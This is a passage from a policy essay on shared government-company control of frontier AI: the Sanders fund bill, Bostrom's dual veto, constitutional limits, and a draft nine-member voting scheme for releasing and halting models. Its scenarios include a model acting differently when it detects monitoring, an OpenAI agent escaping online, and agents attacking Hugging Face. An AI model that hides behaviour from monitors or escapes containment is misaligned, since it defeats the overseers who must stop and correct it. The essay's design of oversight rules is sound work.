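The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, less running costs. If it were worth $7 trillion, that would be about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American if Congress paid it all out directly. A halt that cut the fund's value by 10% would cost each person about $100 a year, and people would surely complain to the commissioners.

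American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* and R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* oppose the bill. Both groups also oppose smaller government stakes, and R Street worries that the bill will make those seem more acceptable.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz are also suspicious of voluntary deals between companies and the White House. They expect such deals to be negotiated in private and to give the government shares without votes, which a later administration could give up. The Intel deal fits this description fairly well.

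The legal argument over the tax began before the bill was published. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argued that taking half of a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax need not be paid in cash, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports non-cash taxes, but it gives weaker support for taking half the control of a company, because the property Maryland collected carried no voting rights.

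The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) takes no side, noting only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A challenge may not come soon, since BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in August.

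### Bostrom's dual veto

Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal is closest to the present system. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, could forbid a company to release a model or to develop more advanced ones. It would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it.

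Bostrom describes the result as "a kind of dual veto" because the company and the government would both have significant power. The company could decline to build or sell something the government would allow, and the government could block something the company wanted to sell.

Requiring both the government and the company to approve a model works as a double safeguard only if both are willing to object. Suppose the government objects to 70% of unsafe models and the company, independently, does the same. They would let 9% of unsafe models through. If the company objected to only 20% because it wanted the revenue, they would let 24% through, not much better than the 30% that the government would miss alone.

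The two vetoes also have different defaults. Without a licensing law, a company can release a model unless the government acts to stop it, so a government that never replied would in effect consent. Informal pressure can still work. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a recent incident in which government directives forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline. They see this as a reason for companies to prefer a written law.

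Bostrom recognises that ordinary regulation would probably be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, an oversight board or even a public-private partnership. The oversight board and the partnership could become hybrid bodies, but he does not propose voting rules for either.

Bostrom proposes several classes of shares. In his example, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A, while the other two could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. Bostrom calls the numbers illustrative, but they show how little open investment might affect control. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, class C would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government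 with a fifth of all the shares, all in class A, would have less than 2%.

The best argument for the model is probably that it could start immediately under company law that investors already trust. Bostrom doubts that an Intelsat or a "CERN for AGI", modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory, could be set up in time. A CERN would also have trouble keeping secrets because its staff would come from many countries, and neither would stop rival projects without further agreements. He argues that an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere, whereas many of them could buy shares in a company.

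Forethought objects that company law was never designed to handle political power. If the first AGI gave the company that owned it overwhelming power, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Even if everyone followed the rules, a small group of wealthy investors would control something close to a world government. A government-led coalition of democracies seems safer to Forethought, because other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

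Both objections have some merit, but they depend on different predictions. If AI progress is fast and one project gets far ahead, Forethought's worry about private control matters more. If several companies remain close together, a company is less likely to gain that kind of power, and the years needed to negotiate a treaty seem a bigger drawback. Bostrom calls his model "very imperfect" and concedes that rival countries might be more willing to give up their own projects for a joint international one than for an American company.

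### The President's power to dismiss

American law creates problems for any body on which officials and companies share public power. Sanders's bill would let the President dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to strike down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court held that the President must be able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will because they exercise executive power when they make binding rules, enforce them and sue companies.

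Supporters of the AI commission could argue that it would only vote shares, as any investor does. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power from being fired. It also left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, and on the same day it ruled against Trump's attempt to fire a Fed governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

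Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the AI commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve, but courts would probably not uphold its members' protection from removal by the president. The Supreme Court tied the Fed's possible exception to the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI fund has no such history. The commission would also sit inside the Treasury and use its votes to promote public safety, which looks more like governing than investing.

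If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, it would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as the Supreme Court has usually done in similar cases. The President could then dismiss at will the commissioners who vote half the shares in every large AI company. The party limit and the congressional lists would restrict whom he could appoint, but not whom he could remove. With no quorum rule, he might dismiss four commissioners and leave the other three in charge. Congress could reduce this danger by providing that the fund's votes lapse, or pass to someone else, if a court strikes down the protection.

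### Private members with public power

The Constitution also limits who can exercise federal power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), anyone with a continuing position and significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. By default, the President appoints officers with the Senate's consent. If a hybrid body could issue binding orders to the whole AI industry, its company representatives would probably count as officers, so the companies could not choose them on their own.

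Private parties may help exercise public power only if a federal agency supervises them. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for smaller producers, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later the Court upheld a revised law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

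In 2025 the Court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, holding that an agency's approval is enough even if the agency gives it very readily. A panel of companies and experts could therefore recommend safety rules, but it could not share the final decision, which an official would have to make.

Founders might try to avoid the problem by making the body part of the government. Two Supreme Court cases about Amtrak, the passenger railway, show what would count as part of the government. In 1995 the Court held that Amtrak was part of the government when it came to free speech and had to respect it, because Congress had created the railway by law for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental in a separation-of-powers dispute, citing political control of its board, mission and budget.

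Under the 1995 test, a body created by Congress would probably be governmental if five of its nine members were permanent government appointees, but probably not if only three were. An AI company that gave up exactly half its shares under Sanders's bill would probably remain private, because Congress did not create it and the fund would not be guaranteed a board majority.

A hybrid body would still face legal problems if it became governmental. Freight railways challenged a law that let Amtrak, which runs trains on their tracks, help write performance standards that affected them. In 2016 an appeals court struck the law down because it gave a self-interested company power over its competitors. The law also let an arbitrator make a binding decision if Amtrak and its regulator deadlocked. The court rejected this too, because the arbitrator had not been appointed in the way the Constitution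 requires for federal officers. A hybrid body that relied on an outside expert to break ties over public rules could fail for the same reason.

Emergency halts raise the question of whether a private body can act before a government agency reviews its decision, which courts have not settled. Congress let a private Horseracing Authority investigate and punish people in the sport, subject to later review by the FTC. One appeals court found this unconstitutional, partly because penalties could take effect before the FTC reviewed them. Another upheld the law, partly because the FTC could write rules in advance that tightened its control. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending.

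If the stricter view prevails, Congress could not safely let a private panel halt any company's model immediately and leave an agency to review the order afterwards. An official on duty would have to approve each halt, or the agency would have to set the conditions for a halt in advance. A company halting its own model would not face this problem, because it would not be using public power.

This suggests that a hybrid body has a stronger legal basis if it controls only one project and gets its authority from the company's consent. The company could agree in its charter or by contract to give officials votes on its releases, but the contract could not give the body power over a competitor that had not signed it. Congress might also have to approve the arrangement. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* notes that the government needs specific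 authority from Congress to create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency.

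## A draft set of rules, tested on four situations

The earlier cases differ most in who could block a decision and in what happened when nobody gave way.

| Case | Who could block | What ended a deadlock | How one interest gained too much control | Who paid for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Comsat alone; for a while, a united Europe | For some decisions, a threshold that fell after 60 days | Comsat managed the system and held the most votes | Mostly the members |
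| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The directors elected by shareholders | The government took over both companies | Managers chose what directors saw, and lobbyists weakened the regulator | Shareholders, while taxpayers carried the risk |
| Urenco | Any of three governments, on listed matters | Negotiation, sometimes for years | Two governments earn dividends from exports they control | Almost nobody, after the Khan theft |
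| Eurofighter | Any of four governments | Negotiation, with a deadline that had no effect | Each country wanted work for its own industry | Taxpayers |
| FCAS fighter | Dassault or Airbus | The governments abandoned the aircraft | Each company protected its own share of the work | Taxpayers |
| ITER | Any of seven members, on the largest decisions | Concessions to Japan, then a stronger Director-General | Members influenced senior appointments | The members |
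| Challenger | Thiokol, in practice | Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection | Thiokol wanted to keep a major customer | Mostly the government, though Thiokol lost some profit |
| US Steel | The President, on listed decisions | A telephone call | The White House used a security veto to protect jobs | The company, if a veto is mistaken |
| OpenAI | Its managers, boards and safety committee | In 2023, staff threatened to leave | Most of the committee's overseers also sit on the company's board | Unclear, because courts have not settled the law |

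Intelsat had the clearest rule for what would happen if members failed to agree, and it favoured going ahead. A body that controls frontier AI needs an equally clear rule, but probably one that favours caution.

### The draft

No government or company has proposed the rules below. They are this reference's own draft, and the numbers are a starting point for negotiation.

1. The government, the company and a group of independent technical experts have three members each. Every member has one vote.
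2. Releasing a model, or allowing a new kind of use, needs six votes, including at least one from each group.
3. Any three members, or any two experts, can halt a model for 14 days, whether the company is training it, testing it or selling it.
4. A duty officer can halt a model at once. Members review the halt within 24 hours, and it ends unless three of them, or two experts, adopt it. If they fail to hold the review, the model stays off.
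5. Restarting a model needs the same vote as releasing it. Members vote on day 14. If the vote fails, the halt continues and they vote again every 14 days.
6. Members whose halt ends in a restart cannot halt the same model again within a year unless someone who did not support the first halt joins them.
7. Every halt and every vote that blocks a release or restart carries written reasons and a named author.

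An abstention has the same effect as a vote against a release, because the threshold is a fixed number of votes.

| Members acting together | Can block a release? | Can start a halt? | Can block a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officials or two company representatives | No | No | No |
| Two experts | No | Yes | No |
| Three members from more than one group | No | Yes | No |
| All three members of one group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
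| Any four members | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft therefore lets a small minority stop a model for two weeks but requires more support to keep it off. With the error rates from the earlier seven-member example, members would approve 2.5% of unsafe models for release and reject 9% of safe ones. They would fail to halt 0.4% of unsafe models but halt 29% of safe ones. The real figures would be worse if members all relied on the same report.

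### The night before a release

Suppose the body has approved a release by eight votes to one. The evening before the release, a company evaluator finds that the model behaved differently in four of 200 test runs when it detected that software was monitoring it. The evaluator sends the result to all nine members.

The three company representatives want to go ahead because the model behaved normally in 98% of the runs. Two officials and one expert agree with them. The other official and the other two experts want to stop. The six votes in favor, with at least one from each group, would be enough to approve the model again. But three members can halt the release, and the halt takes priority, so the model is not released in the morning.

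During the next two weeks, evaluators repeat the test. If they trace the odd behaviour to a fault in the test software, the same six members can release the model on day 14. If they can't explain it and the third expert changes sides, only five members, none of them experts, still support the release, so the model stays off.

If a halt needed four members, the model would be released on schedule. Removing the two experts' special power would not change the outcome here, because an official agreed with them, but it would if that official had sided with the other officials.

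To avoid repeating the Challenger mistake, the company should have to show with written evidence on day 14 that the model is safe enough. The company might accept this, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper also acknowledges that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

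### A military use that the company opposes

Now suppose the defence department wants to use the model to select targets for drones, and the company thinks this is wrong. Under the draft, a new kind of use needs six votes, as a release does.

All three officials vote for the proposal and all three company representatives vote against it. The three experts test the model, find that it identifies targets reliably, and vote for the proposal. It has six votes but none from the company, so it fails. If one company representative changed sides, it would pass by seven votes to two. The company's veto works only if all three of its representatives vote against a proposal, so the company would probably tell them to vote as a bloc.

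If the rules didn't require a vote from each group, the officials and the experts could commit the company's model to military use against the company's will. That would make it harder to persuade any company to join. Many of the company's engineers might also leave, and the government would then control a model that few people knew how to maintain.

The experts know whether the model works but have no special authority on whether the use is right. If all three abstained for that reason, the proposal would fail even if every official and company representative supported it. The charter should therefore ask the experts to vote only on whether the model is reliable and safe for the proposed use.

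The government could still buy a similar model from a competitor, or its three members could halt the company's civilian model and offer to lift the halt in exchange for the military contract. The draft needs to prevent them from using a halt as leverage without taking away their power to stop a dangerous model.

### An incident that cannot wait

The escape at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 gives a realistic timetable for an emergency. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and that a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

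Under the draft, the duty officer could order a halt without anyone's permission or a vote by the nine members. If the officer did so on acknowledging the alert, and the machinery worked as OpenAI's *Control Room* describes, the model's output would stop about 16 minutes after the first query.

The nine members vote at the review. Suppose two experts and one official want to keep the model off, while the other six consider the problem solved. Three votes are enough to turn the officer's order into a 14-day halt. If only one expert and one official wanted to keep it off, the halt would end at the review.

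Requiring the officer to get one member's consent would prevent some false alarms. But an hour spent trying to reach a member would allow about 350 more actions at the average pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the rule instead let the officer's halt lapse after 24 hours without a review, a model that escaped on the first day of a holiday might restart because too few members answered the phone.

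The September failure was mechanical, and no voting rule could have corrected it. The body should test the switch regularly. In an executive order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, tells state officials to do the same for the kill switch he wants for frontier models. A switch for a model in public use would be harder to build. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control.

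A restart can also be partial. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI examined its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and gave priority to safety research when moving work to more secure systems. The nine members could likewise restart low-risk work first and vote separately on giving the model tools or internet access.

### Should a halt lapse or continue?

Suppose the officials retaliate for losing the vote on drones by halting the civilian model, citing an unspecified security risk. On day 14, all three company representatives and all three experts vote to restart it. The vote fails because none of the six is an official. It fails again on days 28 and 42. Under the draft rules, the officials can keep the model off indefinitely.

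One remedy is to make halts expire, but its effect depends on who can renew them. The table compares the draft with two alternatives in which a halt ends on day 14 unless enough members renew it. The last two rows use the same error rates as before and assume that members reassess the evidence independently on day 14.

| Who wants the model to stay off | Halt continues unless six vote to restart, with one from each group | Halt lapses unless three members or two experts renew it | Halt lapses unless five members renew it |
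|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | Stays off | Returns | Returns |
| Two experts | Returns | Stays off | Returns |
| One member of each group | Returns | Stays off | Returns |
| Three officials | Stays off | Stays off | Returns |
| Three experts and one official | Stays off | Stays off | Returns |
| Any five members | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
| Unsafe models that return | 2.5% | 0.4% | 10% |
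| Safe models that stay off | 9% | 29% | 2% |

Letting the original minority renew its own halt would be stricter than letting the halt continue, although it sounds more lenient. Two experts could keep a model off for years while the other seven members wanted it back on. This rule would not stop the officials either, because they could sign a new order every fortnight.

Requiring five votes to renew a halt would block the officials, but it would also bring back a model that all three experts and an official thought was unsafe. If one halted model in ten is unsafe, the draft's rule does less expected harm than the five-vote rule when returning an unsafe model is more than about nine times as bad as keeping a safe one off for another 14 days. Most people would put that ratio far above nine for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but below nine for a model with a minor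 fault in its spelling checker.

A halt should therefore continue when the votes are split. The draft needs one change to deal with the officials. From the second restart vote, on day 28, the six votes must include a company representative and an expert but need not include an official. The three company representatives and three experts could then restart the civilian model on day 28. Officials with real evidence would have had four weeks to convince one of the other six members, which would give them the four votes needed to block the restart. If members vote independently, the change barely affects the share of unsafe models that return, because it adds only one way of reaching exactly six votes.

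The officials would still have some leverage. If the model earned $10 million a day, a 28-day halt would cost the company $280 million, which might be enough to make it accept the drone contract. Rule 6 would prevent the officials from halting the same model again for a year unless someone outside their group joined them, but they could halt the next model. The written reasons would help limit this, because the experts could test for a specific security flaw within days, and a vague answer would make the officials' motive look suspicious.

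A company could misuse halts too. Its three representatives could switch off a version that the government relies on and demand a higher price for the next contract. The draft leaves them this power because otherwise the body could make a company run a model that its own staff considered unsafe. The contract should instead require the company to refund the customer and to keep an earlier approved version running if that version is safe.

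An earlier version would also help hospitals and others who cannot wait for a restart vote. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists moving users to a backup system or an earlier version among the steps the Department of Homeland Security should consider requiring. The bill would let the department order a shutdown with no expiry date after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the model would stay off in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the department did not respond within five days. The model would therefore stay off by default, as it would under the draft, but a single official could order the shutdown and the company would have to go to court to overturn it.

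### Members, evidence and liability

Whoever appoints the three experts gains the most from the draft, so neither officials nor the company should choose all of them. An official who did could halt any model through any two of the experts, and a company that did could restart any model from day 28 without any official's vote.

One solution is for a scientific academy to propose five names for each vacancy. The officials strike out two, the company strikes out two, and the remaining person gets the seat. Each side can exclude the candidates it distrusts most, but neither can pick a favourite. Experts would serve a single six-year term, with one seat changing every two years. They could not work for the company or its competitors for several years afterwards.

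The President and the company would each choose their own representatives. The draft should require the officials to come from at least two agencies, though this would achieve little if the President told them all how to vote. At least one company representative should be a safety engineer, so that someone voting has seen the tests first-hand.

If the government left all its seats vacant, as it did at Fannie Mae, no release could pass. Outgoing members should therefore stay until their successors arrive, and each group should name substitutes.

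The substitutes also solve a problem with recusal (withdrawing from a vote because of a conflict of interest). Suppose two of the three experts own shares in a competitor and must withdraw. If nobody replaced them, the remaining expert could block any release alone, but the expert group could no longer start a halt by itself. Each recusal would also have the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold would still be six. Members should declare their interests when they join, and the other two groups should decide disputed cases before the evidence arrives.

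The President can dismiss officials, and the company can replace its representatives. A halt order should remain valid after the member who issued it leaves, so that nobody can cancel it by removing that member. An expert should lose their seat only for listed misconduct, such as taking money from the company, and only if six members agree, including another expert. The list would never include disagreeing with a release.

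All nine members should get the complete test logs and every staff objection at the same time as the company's managers. They should be able to question any employee without a manager's permission. When someone orders a halt, the company should have to keep the model's weights and activity records, as the Kill Switch bill would require. Otherwise a quick reset might destroy evidence that members need for the restart vote.

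Checking the evidence is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A budget committee would be tempted to cut this spending, so any cut should require the consent of two experts. The experts should also have money for tests that the company does not design or run.

Members and duty officers would have the limited indemnity described earlier. Without it, rule 7 might discourage people from ordering halts, because a named author would be an easy target for a lawsuit. The indemnity does not cover concealment. If a manager in the first situation had kept the evaluator's result from the other members until after the release, the manager would lose the indemnity and the company would lose the state's cover.

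### Will rivals move faster?

OpenAI has made this objection itself. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from ai-today.org, the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It says its own pause in training and testing hurt its competitive position. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after other training had resumed.

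The draft rules would add some delay, but perhaps not much. With the illustrative error rates, members would halt 29% of safe models, and about nine in ten of those would restart on day 14. The average delay would be four or five days per safe model. OpenAI's voluntary pauses in August and September each lasted longer than that. Some delays would be much longer than the average, though, and a competitor could gain a month or more while a divided body kept voting.

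Four or five days would matter a great deal if two projects were nearly level, but very little if one were six months ahead. Forethought lists falling behind competitors as a drawback of an international project compared with a purely American project. But Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Shared control is therefore easier for a project with a comfortable lead, or for several projects that follow the same rules.

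OpenAI prefers common rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before its models pass agreed limits. It has not said exactly where the first limit should be. Companies may also risk legal trouble by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A law that set the same limits for everyone would reduce that risk and answer much of the objection, but only within one country.

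### Capturing the experts

The draft gives two experts more power than any other two members, so companies and officials would have a strong reason to court them. A company that won over all three experts would still need an official's vote to release a model. But the change that stops officials from prolonging a halt would also let that company restart a model after 28 days, even if every official opposed it. Protecting companies from the government in this way makes the experts' independence more important.

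Bribery is probably a smaller danger than friendship and dependence. The experts would spend years working with the company's engineers, and many would have trained with them. If the company also supplied all their evidence, they could come to share its blind spots without noticing. Single terms, independent tests and a ban on later jobs with the company would help, but would not make three specialists think differently from others in their field. At least one should come from another safety-critical industry, such as aviation or nuclear power.

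Capture would also leave some evidence under rule 7. After a few years, outsiders could compare each expert's written reasons with what happened to the models. An expert who always voted with the company and was often wrong would look either captured or incompetent, and in both cases the body would be better off without that expert. This works only if the body publishes the reasons, after removing details that would help attackers.

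### When the government ignores the charter

A government can override any charter by passing a law, and officials can sometimes do it with a request. In a case that involved no hybrid body, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

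The Kill Switch bill would give the Department of Homeland Security formal power to stop a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, and that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy's bill would instead leave the kill switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September.

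Lieu's bill would not replace the nine members. The department could act only after an incident such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a model evading its controls, and incidents during structured testing would not count. The bill would not have covered the worrying result on the night before release. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, since that began inside a test of an unreleased model. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned more than that from the model, it could pay the fine and still make money, although the government could also take it to court.

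An order to stop is also the less dangerous kind of override, because somebody can restart a safe model later. An order forcing the company to release a model, share its weights or supply the drones would be harder to reverse. No voting rule can prevent such an order if Congress passes a law requiring it and the courts uphold that law.

The founders can still make an override public and expensive. The charter could require any official who asks the company to bypass a vote to do so in writing, and the company to send the request to all nine members and to Congress. The contract could make the government pay for all the harm from a release that the body had rejected. A determined president might accept those terms, but other officials would have to approve the money and sign their names.
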